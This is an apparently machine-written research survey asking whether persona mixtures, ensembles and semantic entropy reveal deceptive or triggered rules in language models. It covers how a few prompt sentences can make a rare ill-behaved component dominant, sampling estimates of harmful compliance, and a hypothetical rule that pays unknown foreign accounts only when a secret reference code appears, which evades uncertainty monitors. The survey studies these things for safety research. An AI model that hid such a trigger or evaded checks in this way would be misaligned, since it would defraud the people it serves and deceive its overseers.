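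An intermediate possibility is a router, a simple mechanism that learns during post-training which character to present. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train the network to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It might learn a version of Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Switching to Bob would mislead the user even though neither character lies.

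These views have different consequences for a safety method that compares personas. Suppose an overseer can run two personas separately on the request to pay an unknown foreign account, then apply the minimum rule to their answers.

| Source of the deception | Chance of approval, first persona | Chance of approval, second persona | Chance of a query |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deceptive persona beside an honest one | 0.9 | 0.1 | 80% |
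| A router that switches from a careful accountant to a gullible clerk | 0.1 | 0.9 | 80% |
| Aims of the network that affect every persona | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0% |

The comparison works against a deceptive persona, and even against a router if the overseer can run the persona that the router would have replaced. It fails if the deception affects whatever produces all the personas. Adding more personas would not help, because the same network would produce their answers too.

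Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect personas to explain most goal-directed behavior. Post-training may mainly draw out abilities the network already has, and adapting an existing character is probably the simplest way to fit conversations with a helpful assistant. Both reasons could stop applying if post-training becomes much longer. Networks that learn chess or Go from scratch by reinforcement learning pursue goals without any human characters to copy, so much longer post-training could also produce aims that belong to no persona. Marks and colleagues did not find the theory less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they are unsure whether it will remain as useful.

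One of their experiments counts against the pure operating-system view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a harmless puzzle about dice and a script for poisoning a city's water. The message stopped just before the result, so the model had to continue the user's words, not the Assistant's. It gave "heads", which meant the puzzle, a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. The preference persisted across 50 versions of the experiment, while the base model usually gave the two results nearly equal probabilities.

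The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected text that the Assistant was not writing. This could be because the network has aims of its own, because the Assistant's traits carry over into everything the model writes, or because the model has learned to expect stories to turn out as the Assistant would like. Marks and colleagues do not think the evidence settles which explanation is right.

### Who is speaking and what is true

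Even if every aim belongs to a persona, personas may disagree for reasons other than uncertainty. A model playing Aristotle says that the Sun goes around the Earth, but as an assistant it says the opposite. This disagreement doesn't require a query, because the model isn't in doubt about astronomy.

Sturgeon and colleagues tested this distinction on 15 historical personas, ten of them real people such as Darwin. They trained a linear probe on 1,600 statements to tell from a network's activations whether a statement was true, scaling it so that false statements scored 0 on average and true ones scored 1. Then they scored falsehoods that each persona would have believed, such as the claim that light travels through an invisible "aether". They also had the model assert a falsehood, then measured how often it stood by the claim when challenged and checked whether it would reason from the claim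 when answering other questions.

| Training of a 70-billion-parameter model | Rise in the probe's score for falsehoods | Stands by them when challenged | Reasons from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| A longer course of character training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row uses different falsehoods. Its probe score is for denials of historical atrocities and praise for those who committed them, while the other two figures cover a wider set of statements. In the first row, which is the most relevant to ordinary role play, the models took on the character almost perfectly but still represented its errors as errors. Simple prompting also changed what the model said far more than it changed the probe's score.

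Andreas argued that a model trained on authors who contradict each other need not encode any belief of its own. These results suggest that the models do encode something like a common record of what is true, and that characters can contradict this record without changing it. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that the probe may instead detect how coherent or likely a statement is.

Characters that draw on the same record also share its errors. Shanahan and colleagues describe a chatbot whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, so it names France, the 2018 winner, as the current champion. A sports reporter, a referee and a historian simulated by the same network would all say France. As with two copies of Diverting, comparing them would not reveal the error. Emergent misalignment might similarly affect other characters, because it seems to change the record itself.

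### Personas as a committee

In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) ran a simulated social network in which four models each played ten characters, and rotated which model played which character over 24 runs. The model behind a character explained 31.7% of the variation in how many comments its posts received, and the persona explained 5.6%. On data held out from the fit, the persona had no predictive value. Word choice was enough to identify the model 92% of the time and the persona 33% of the time. The persona figure is still 14 times better than chance, so personas did affect word choice. These results cover style and popularity, but they don't show whether personas make different mistakes, as the members of a committee need to.

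Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, had three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat judge whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. Ji prompted one to act as a skeptic, one as an advocate for the claim and one as a domain expert. Across six datasets, the advocate's and the expert's errors had a correlation of 0.86. The skeptic's errors correlated at 0.52 with the advocate's and 0.65 with the expert's. Ji also tried seven rewrites of the prompts, but 49 of 120 test items remained wrong under the original and every rewrite.

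For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent judges with the same value is roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ji's correlations average 0.67, so the three personas were equivalent to about 1.3 independent judges. Asking one model repeatedly without personas provides even less independent information. According to *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, errors in two estimates from the same model typically correlate at 0.906, which makes 30 estimates equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones.

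The skeptic was the most useful member of the panel, and on one dataset its errors correlated with the advocate's at only 0.29. But it may have contributed a stricter standard of proof rather than a different view of the facts. The best rewritten prompt told the skeptic to accept fair paraphrases and to reject unsupported claims instead of abstaining. This prompt corrected seven items, all of which the original panel had abstained on, so it only moved the panel's threshold and added no new evidence.

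Making personas more distinct can make their errors somewhat more independent. In *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026), personas with more sharply defined perspectives had a 19% lower correlation between their errors and gained more from a majority vote, although each was less accurate alone. Using different models doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a Gemma judge's errors resembled those of a large Qwen model more closely than a smaller Qwen model's errors did.

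Personas do better on the three requirements than on these measures of independence. A fixed network with a fixed persona prompt is a complete rule, and running it alone gives a separate prediction, though that prediction may not match any component of the model's own mixture. Kang and colleagues point out that a short description fits many people, so two runs may produce two incompatible characters. In *R²A*, Zhang, You and colleagues (2026) found that one "accountable professional" prompt improved performance on some tasks and harmed it on others. They propose that the character a prompt produces depends on the task.

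As with stored dropout masks, an overseer could give the prompts lasting weights based on how well each predicted the manager's past decisions. The model's own weights on personas do not carry over between conversations.

Personas may cover rival hypotheses about conduct better than rival hypotheses about fact, and deception is partly a question of conduct. Training text describes many scrupulous accountants, so a committee of personas could well include one who would refuse to pay an unknown foreign account. But if the network has wrongly learned that the account belongs to a regular supplier, the scrupulous accountant will approve the payment too. Assistant training may also narrow the range of personas, as Kang and colleagues found, so that a request for an accountant produces the Assistant with an accountant's vocabulary.

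## What does the persona mixture imply about rare behavior?

If a language model is a mixture of personas, training can make a harmful persona very unlikely without removing it. The model may then behave well in nearly every test. But the weight on each persona changes with the text in the prompt, so a small weight can grow. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) used a framework they call Behavior Expectation Bounds to calculate how much text is enough to make such a persona dominant.

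### How a small weight grows

The framework scores every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on one kind of behavior, such as honesty. It judges a model by the average score of the next sentence it writes, and splits the model's distribution over whole texts into two parts:

P(text) = α × P₋(text) + (1 − α) × P₊(text)

P₋ is the ill-behaved part of the mixture and P₊ is the rest, which is well-behaved. Each may combine many personas. In this section, α is the weight of P₋ before any prompt, not the threshold in the minimum rule.

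Two more numbers, β and γ, describe the parts. β measures how different the two parts' predictions are. When both parts predict the next sentence of a text sampled from P₋, the KL divergence between their predictions must exceed β on average, however long the text is. γ is a negative number, and P₋'s average score must be at most γ after every prompt.

Bayes' rule then gives the odds of P₋ against P₊ after a prompt:

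odds = α / (1 − α) × P₋(prompt) / P₊(prompt)

Each sentence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. In text sampled from P₋, the logarithm of this ratio averages more than β per sentence, so the total over n sentences averages more than βn. At least one text must reach that average, and that text multiplies the odds by at least e^(βn). The table shows this minimum growth for α = 10⁻⁹ and β = 5.

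| Sentences in the prompt | Weight of the ill-behaved part |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000000001 |
| 1 | 0.00000015 |
| 2 | 0.00002 |
| 3 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.986 |

As P₋ takes over, the whole model's average score approaches that of P₋. Wolf and colleagues prove that the gap is at most (2/α) × e^(−βn). To bring the gap below a chosen margin ε, it is enough to have

n = (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) / β

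With ε = 0.1, this is (20.7 + 2.3 + 1.4) / 5, or about five sentences. The model's average score is then below γ + 0.1.

Because the formula contains the logarithm of α, making the ill-behaved part a thousand times rarer adds only 1.4 sentences to the sufficient length. Sampling 100 answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds log 100 / β, or only about one sentence. Under further assumptions, opening instructions that encourage good behavior increase the sufficient length in proportion to their own length. In a conversation, the model's well-behaved replies have a similar effect because they count as evidence for P₊.

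### Stand-ins for the two parts

Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B chat, an openly available assistant. They acknowledge that there is no natural way to extract a language model's true components, so they used separate models as stand-ins. For P₋ they fine-tuned a copy of the assistant to be disagreeable, and for P₊ they used the original. On text from the disagreeable copy, the divergence between the two models' predictions stayed above about 20 nats per sentence, which suggests a β near 20.

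In a second experiment, the researchers gave both models increasingly long texts from the disagreeable copy. If the assistant is a mixture that contains this copy, the divergence between the two models should start near log 1/α, fall by about β per sentence and approach zero after (log 1/α) / β sentences. The fitted ratio was about 3, and the assistant's average behavior score got worse after a similar number of sentences. Putting instructions to behave well at the start delayed the change by about one sentence.

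The experiments support the claim that a few sentences of context can undo an assistant's good behavior. They are weaker evidence that the assistant is a mixture, since a model that merely continues patterns in its context could converge the same way. The fitted numbers also don't agree well. A β of 20 and a ratio of 3 imply that α is about 10⁻²⁶, while the paper reports a range of roughly 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻⁸. One reason may be that the original assistant stands for the well-behaved part in the first experiment and for the whole mixture in the second.

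For the pretrained version of the model, which had no assistant training, the estimate of β was a fifth as large. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that alignment training makes bad behavior less likely but easier to distinguish from good behavior. If so, training could make a model easier to misalign. For example, if training lowers α from 0.01 to 10⁻⁹ but raises β from 1 to 5, the sufficient length falls from 8.3 sentences to 4.9.

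*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) later derived a formula for how a Bayesian learner's predictions improve with each example in a prompt. The formula separates a behavior's prior weight from how readily a model learns it in context. The paper fitted the formula to language models and found that alignment training had lowered the prior weight of harmful behavior in Llama 3.1 8B, but the model could still learn that behavior from examples just as well. This is consistent with the theorem, in which a bad component becomes rarer but stays reachable.

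The fit does not prove that the models follow Bayes' rule. For small networks trained on a known mixture, the Bayesian formula and three non-Bayesian ones described the learning curves about equally well. The Bayesian formula did better only when fitted to the first 5% of each curve and used to predict the rest. Its typical error was then 4.9% of the average value, compared with 6.2% to 11.4% for the others.

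### What the theorem assumes

The split into P₋ and P₊ is not unique, as with any mixture inferred from predictions alone, but the proof works for every split that meets its conditions. Once a split holds for whole texts, the shift in weights follows from the rules of conditional probability.

The demanding condition is that a single α must work for texts of every length. Because α × P₋(text) can't exceed P(text), no text can be more than 1/α times as probable under P₋ as under the whole model. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of writing a certain bad sentence at each step, whatever came before, so no prompt can make it behave worse. A component that always writes this sentence makes 100 repetitions 10²⁰⁰ times as probable as the model does, so its weight can be at most 10⁻²⁰⁰. With β at about 4.6, the formula then requires 101 sentences, more than the 100 that the split covers.

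The theorem therefore depends on whether one bad sentence makes a model more likely to produce others, as it often does in language models. For example, Mixtral readily continued a pattern of silence in the experiment by Cohen, Bengio and colleagues. But Falck and colleagues found departures from Bayesian updating even in simple tasks, so the formula may give the wrong length for a real model.

The theorem does not apply if the ill-behaved component has a weight of exactly zero. Training is unlikely to reduce the weight to zero by making bad outputs rarer. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) argues that methods which only reweight a model's outputs leave every previously possible output possible. Still, the model with the 1% chance shows that every bad sentence can have a positive probability even if no bad component has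 a fixed positive weight.

Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could in theory protect a model whose α is small enough. The formula alone isn't enough to show that a given limit is safe, because it gives a length sufficient to elicit the unwanted behavior, and shorter prompts may also elicit it.

The theorem also requires P₋ to behave badly on average after every prompt. Diverting fails this condition because it handles domestic payments exactly as Careful does. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a rule that behaves well until a trigger appears, which is the kind of deceptive hypothesis that mixture guarantees are meant to guard against.

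### Bounds in opposite directions

A mixture guarantee puts an upper limit on harm because the mixture includes a good hypothesis that can block an action. Wolf and colleagues' theorem shows that harm can still be brought about because a bad component is present. The two results are compatible because they concern different ways of acting and different sources of evidence.

A language model samples from the weighted average. Once P₋ has 98.6% of the weight, P₊ has almost no influence on the next sentence. Under the minimum rule, P₊ could still block a bad sentence with its remaining 1.4% if the threshold for the top set is 1%. But one more sentence of the same kind would cut P₊'s weight to about 0.01% and remove it from the top set, so the minimum rule also fails if an attacker can supply the evidence.

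Cohen and colleagues' imitator avoids this problem because it updates its weights only on actions the demonstrator chose. In Behavior Expectation Bounds, every sentence in the prompt counts as evidence, whoever wrote it. An overseer who weighted personas by the manager's past decisions would have the same protection as the imitator, as long as the text of new requests didn't count as evidence.

### Measuring rare behavior directly

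The theorem shows that a rare behavior is reachable but not how often it occurs in ordinary use. The simplest way to estimate the frequency is to sample many answers. If an event has probability p, the chance of missing it in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, so seeing a one-in-a-million failure at least once with 95% confidence takes about three million samples. Estimating p accurately takes more, because it requires seeing several failures.

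Such rare events matter for widely used systems. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier et al., 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a one-in-a-million failure would happen about 2,500 times a day.

The failure rate alone doesn't show whether a model contains a bad persona. A model containing a persona that always fails, with a weight of one in a million, has the same failure rate as a model with a single rule that fails at random once in a million answers. But if a failed answer stays in the context, the first model will almost certainly fail again, while the second still has a one-in-a-million chance of failing. The methods described in the rest of this section estimate the chance of a single failure, so they can't distinguish the two models.

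*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can comply with a harmful request in some of its answers even when its most probable answer does not. The researchers gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests without any special tricks. Llama-3.1-8B's most probable answer complied for 1.6% of the requests, but at least one of 10,000 sampled answers complied for 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five by both measures, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

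Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They alter the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and then correct for the change. Suppose 20% of the altered model's answers are harmful, and each of these is 2,000 times as probable as under the original model. Each then counts as 1/2,000 of a failure, so the original model's estimated failure rate is 0.2/2,000, or one in 10,000. The method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

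The altered model resembles the ill-behaved stand-in Wolf and colleagues used, but it doesn't have to be a true component, because the correction accounts for the difference. But it must be able to produce every harmful answer the original can. The method also needs access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm.

The estimated chance of a harmful answer applies only to the exact wording of a request. Rewording one request, without any attempt to trick the model, raised the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B from about one in seven million to one in 700.

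Liu and colleagues do not use the altered model. Their method extends many partial answers at once, and at intervals it copies those that seem likely to lead to the rare event and drops some of the others. For example, it might replace a partial answer of weight 0.01 with ten copies of weight 0.001, which keeps the total weight the same. The estimate is correct on average even if the method copies the wrong ones, but it becomes noisier. On a small story-writing model, the best versions needed about half as many samples as direct sampling, while one poor version needed more than twice as many.

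On three categories of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B, their average estimates were off by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for Angell and colleagues' method with the same number of samples. But these failures occurred in 0.25% to 3.8% of answers, far more often than the failures that direct sampling cannot find.

### Forecasting from the worst cases

A developer also needs to know about requests that nobody has tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the worst requests in a small test. They estimate the probability of a bad answer to each request, then fit a trend to the ten highest probabilities. The form of the trend comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. Under this trend, each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies the negative logarithm of the highest probability by a constant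 factor.

Suppose that the worst of 100 requests has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks from 6 to 4, which is two thirds of its original size. Applying the same factor to each further tenfold increase gives a forecast exponent of 2.67 for 10,000 requests, a probability of about 0.2%, and 1.78 for 100,000 requests, a probability of about 1.7%.

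When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. They assume that later requests come from the same distribution as the tested ones, but attackers may send different kinds of requests. A rule like Diverting could also make the forecast wrong. If no tested request involves an unknown foreign account, the ten highest probabilities may not indicate how the model would handle a request that does.

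In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) suggest defining a distribution of inputs wide enough to give some probability to anything a model might receive in use, then estimating how often the model would do something catastrophic. A failure on even one input in a billion would count, though finding it by direct sampling would take about three billion inputs.

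The tests of the estimation step used transformers with one to four layers. Each method had to estimate how often a random input makes a given token the model's top choice, using at most 65,536 runs of the model. The true probabilities were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

One method, importance sampling, searched for inputs that produce the token. Another recorded the activations just before the output for each sample and split them into two uncorrelated parts. It treated the parts as independent and combined every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Importance sampling was more accurate, but it can fail if the search finds no input that triggers the behavior, whereas the recombination method doesn't need to find one.

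*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports problems with both approaches. For the rarest tokens, the search often found no examples and returned an estimate of zero. Recombination tended to overestimate because uncorrelated parts of the activations are not necessarily independent.

Their own method also works on activations, but it divides a rare event into a series of more common steps. For instance, it can split an event with a probability of 10⁻⁸ into eight steps, each with a probability of one in ten given the previous ones. It relies on a fitted model of typical activations, so errors in that model affect the estimate. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the method beat recombination in the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it in the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much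 more, recombination could do better because its errors were mostly overestimates. Parulekar and Liu conclude that a method that overestimates may be preferable for auditing catastrophic risks.

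## Does semantic entropy measure disagreement between hypotheses?

Sampling one model many times can also help catch ordinary mistakes. A model that keeps changing its answer to a question probably can't answer it reliably, and self-consistency methods treat agreement among samples as a sign of confidence. Semantic entropy, the best-known measure of this kind, requires only one network, so it would be a convenient substitute for a list of hypotheses if the changing answers came from rival rules.

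### From answers to entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, first sample several answers to a question from one model, changing only the random seed. They then group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do for the capital of France. Another language model judges the entailment. Finally, they add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and calculate

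semantic entropy = −Σ P(group) log P(group), summed over groups

If the model's probabilities are not available, each group's share of the samples can replace them, with similar results.

Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gives an example from a small Qwen model. On a multiple-choice question whose right answer was B, five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. The groups have shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, so the entropy is

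−0.4 log₂ 0.4 − 3 × 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.53 + 1.39 = 1.92 bits

Five identical answers would give an entropy of 0 bits, and five different answers would give 2.32 bits. The entropy here was 1.92 bits, above the chosen threshold of 1.34, so the system passed the question to a larger model, which answered B. This works like a query to a trusted person, except that the question goes to a larger model instead.

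The grouping step can separate compatible answers. When a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others, Farquhar and colleagues' method put the answers in different groups and treated the model as uncertain.

### How well it detects false answers

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily with the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes correctly named the protein variant KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly named KRAS G12D.

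"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" tested six models on five sets of questions, with ten samples per question. Its main measure was the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, which is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true. A classifier trained on the model's activations reached 0.687 and did worse when the test questions came from a different dataset.

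Semantic entropy has done less well in later tests. *BEACON* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.60 for semantic entropy alone and 0.82 for a combination of 31 signals that included it. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and reports 0.58 for semantic entropy and 0.77 to 0.92 for probes that read the model's activations. Semantic entropy averaged only 0.12 for wrong answers and 0.06 for right ones, so the models mostly repeated their mistakes.

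Long answers cause a further problem because one false claim often leads to another. For example, a model that gives the wrong city of birth in a biography may then confidently name a school in that city. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) used four Qwen3 models to compare the first false claim in a run with the false claims that immediately followed it. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later claims, and there were nearly four times as many of them.

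### The same wrong answer every time

A consistent error is a wrong answer that a model gives with the same meaning in nearly every sample. Semantic entropy is zero whenever all five samples have the same meaning, whether they are right or wrong. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) report in *Semantic Energy* that nearly half of these unanimous answers were wrong in some datasets. Mudgal found the same problem with Gemma3-1B. Its semantic entropy was close to zero on every dataset even when its answers were wrong, so passing its uncertain questions to a larger model didn't help.

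Ma and colleagues propose a score based on logits instead. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so logits of 5 and 1 give the same prediction as 15 and 11. Their score can distinguish these cases, and they argue that higher logits indicate more training on the topic. On questions with unanimous answers, where semantic entropy necessarily has an AUROC of 0.5, the new score reached 0.59 to 0.67. The improvement is modest, perhaps because the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities and doesn't fix the overall level of the logits. The score also doesn't indicate what the right answer might be.

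Farquhar and colleagues said from the start that their method does not cover consistent errors. They exclude misconceptions learned from training data, and also models whose training has led them to mislead users systematically.

Semantic entropy measures the spread of one model's distribution over meanings, a form of within-model output variance. The spread alone doesn't show whether the question has no single right answer or the model hasn't learned it. If a model guesses equally among four birthplaces for an obscure poet because it hasn't learned the right one, its semantic entropy is 2 bits, all of it epistemic. This contradicts the claim by Ma and colleagues that semantic entropy reflects only aleatoric uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues do not try to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

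### Adding a second model

To measure disagreement between rules, a method needs more than one rule. Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, sample from several models, group all the answers together and average the models' probabilities for each group. The entropy of this average, which they call ensemble semantic entropy, has two parts:

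total entropy = average entropy within models + disagreement between models

Suppose two models each decide whether to pay an unknown foreign account.

| First model approves | Second model approves | Average within models | Disagreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 90% | 10% | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits | 1 bit |
| 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 100% | 100% | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

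In the first row, each model is certain, so its semantic entropy is zero. Sampling either model repeatedly would not show that they disagree, but comparing one answer from each would. *CoE* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result for a similar measure, collaborative entropy. If every model is certain but at least two give different answers, all the collaborative entropy comes from disagreement. The paper also proves that the total is zero only when every model is certain of the same answer, though that answer may be wrong.

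The formula alone does not determine which part represents ignorance. Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, use one model and vary the question instead. "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?" could refer to a team or a player, so the model answers several clarified versions. Disagreement between the answers to different versions counts as aleatoric because it reflects an ambiguous question, while the entropy remaining within each version counts as epistemic. These labels are the reverse of those for an ensemble.

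### Tests of cross-model disagreement

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test, with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers and ten tasks, including trivia, translation and summarization. Its score adds disagreement between models to the spread within one model, using similarity between answers instead of entropy. To keep the comparison fair, the paper uses either ten answers from one model or two from each of the five.

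The combined score had a higher average AUROC on every task. The largest gains were 0.15 on HotpotQA (whose questions require combining several facts), 0.14 on questions within a conversation, and 0.13 on translation from German. For short factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Disagreement between models was also useful where self-consistency fails. Among the 5% of answers that varied least within a model, the wrong ones differed significantly more from other models' answers than the right ones did.

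Disagreement between models was often a worse guide on its own than the spread of one model's answers, for example on trivia questions. A model can be right while the others are wrong, and in summarization many different answers are good. Across datasets, disagreement worked best where the models tended to answer the same questions correctly.

Sun and colleagues tested collaborative entropy on 200 trivia questions. With Llama and Qwen models, its AUROC was 0.683, compared with 0.670 for average semantic entropy. Adding a Mistral model widened the gap to 0.772 versus 0.687. But collaborative entropy did not help the system choose which questions to answer. After the system discarded the most uncertain fifth, accuracy on the rest was 39.4% with either measure.

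Code gives a clearer test of meaning, because two programs can count as equivalent if they produce the same outputs. Wei and colleagues studied easy programming problems on which at least three of six sampled programs were wrong. At least five of the six programs made the same mistake on 31% of these problems for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B. When three of the six programs came from each model, the share fell to 6%.

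They then measured how closely uncertainty tracked the share of hidden tests that the programs passed. A correlation nearer −1 is better.

| Model | Partner | Correlation, model alone | Correlation, with partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GLM4-9B | −0.674 | −0.740 |
| gpt-oss-20B | Qwen3-Coder-30B | −0.596 | −0.712 |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | −0.685 | −0.704 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | −0.675 | −0.675 |

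The gains are larger for partners from different families. Part of the first gain may come from the partner itself, since GLM4-9B had a correlation of −0.737 on its own. Even so, at a threshold that accepted 5% of wrong solutions, adding GLM4-9B to a system using Qwen3-8B raised the share of right solutions accepted from 40% to 72%.

### When the models share the error

Disagreement between models reveals only what Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call the visible part of epistemic uncertainty, which excludes errors that every model shares. In the legal benchmark of *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models are more likely to happen to agree on a wrong answer in multiple-choice tests than in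 programming, because each question has only a few wrong options.

Open-ended forecasts also show shared errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Choosing models from different companies may not prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that a Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the companies had not disclosed any direct relationship between the models.

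Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that similar training data or biases can make models disagree too little. Their gains were small on TruthfulQA, which they attribute to questions with several valid answers, but shared misconceptions could have the same effect. Their conditions for the group of models resemble those for a mixture. The models should cover distinct but plausible interpretations, not be near copies, and be weighted by how credible they are. In practice, Hamidieh and colleagues chose models of similar accuracy and weighted them equally.

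### What calibration adds

Semantic entropy has a good defense for a single model if the model is calibrated. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sample answers and group them by meaning, much as semantic entropy does. A semantically calibrated model, in their sense, is right on, for example, 70% of the questions where its most common answer has 70% of the probability. They tested models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets and found that base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered with a word or a sentence.

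Their explanation starts from the training loss. If a model were right on only 60% of the questions where it was 70% confident, it could lower its loss by making those answers less likely. Pretraining should produce this improvement if it is easy to learn. But the model can only make the change if it can predict its answer before it starts writing. With step-by-step reasoning it often can't, and calibration fails. Reinforcement learning also breaks calibration, so the result may not hold for the assistants most people use.

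Ravanbakhsh and colleagues derive what calibration implies for entropy. Averaged over many questions, a fully calibrated model satisfies

average entropy = aleatoric uncertainty + information in the questions that the model fails to use

If every question has exactly one right answer, the aleatoric part of the entropy is zero, so the spread of a single model's answers measures epistemic uncertainty on average. Consistent errors must also be rare in a calibrated model, because an answer with nearly all the probability is nearly always right.

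A model that gives a wrong answer may still assign the correct one a substantial probability. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined nine Qwen and Llama models at the point where they settled on an answer. In 16% to 47% of their wrong outputs, depending on the model, the correct concept had a probability of at least 20%. An answer with a 20% chance in each sample will appear at least once in ten samples 89% of the time.

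But calibration is also an average, and rare cases hardly affect it. Suppose Diverting gives approval a probability of 0.9 for each of 10,000 payments, all domestic except one. The manager approves each domestic payment with probability 0.9 but would approve the foreign one with probability 0.1. The expected approval rate is 89.99%, so Diverting looks almost perfectly calibrated.

### Samples are not hypotheses

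A system can therefore use semantic entropy to decide when to pass an ordinary question to a person or a better model, which reduces errors. But a learner cannot use it to detect whether rival rules disagree. The safe rule, Careful, and the dangerous rule, Diverting, both have an entropy of 0.47 bits on the foreign payment. Diverting also has an entropy of 0.47 bits on domestic payments, so a threshold low enough to trigger a query about the foreign payment would also trigger one for every domestic payment.

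Semantic entropy doesn't supply separate predictions, because every sample comes from the same rule. If a model outputs "approve" in seven samples and "refuse" in three, neither group of outputs includes a prediction for the next payment. The shares of 0.7 and 0.3 form a single prediction, which contains no more information about rival rules than any other.

The shares aren't lasting weights either. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) points out that a single model's knowledge is fixed, so its chance of answering a given question correctly is the same for every sample. If the third sample is wrong on one question, we can't infer anything from that about the third sample on the next question. The manager's answer to a query could discredit a hypothesis, but it can't do so here because no sample represents a hypothesis.

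Coverage also fails. The samples may not include a right answer, and even if they do, that answer is not a complete rule that is right on other inputs.

Comparing several models supplies separate predictions, and an overseer could weight the models by their past accuracy. But those hypotheses come from training several networks, not from measuring entropy. Coverage is also still hard to achieve, because a mixture guarantee requires one hypothesis that is right throughout. For 98.4% of the questions in the Colombian test, at least one of the 15 models was right, but even the best model was wrong on 9.5%.

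## Would these signals reveal a model that behaves well until a trigger appears?

Mixture guarantees are meant to stop rules of the form "act well unless condition C holds". A single network can compute such a rule and be almost certain of its answer whether or not C holds, so its answers may not vary when it fails.

Suppose a network refuses to pay unknown foreign accounts unless the invoice carries a particular reference code.

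| Reference code on the invoice | Chance of approval | Entropy | Chance that ten samples agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0.001 | 0.01 bits | 99% |
| Present | 0.999 | 0.01 bits | 99% |
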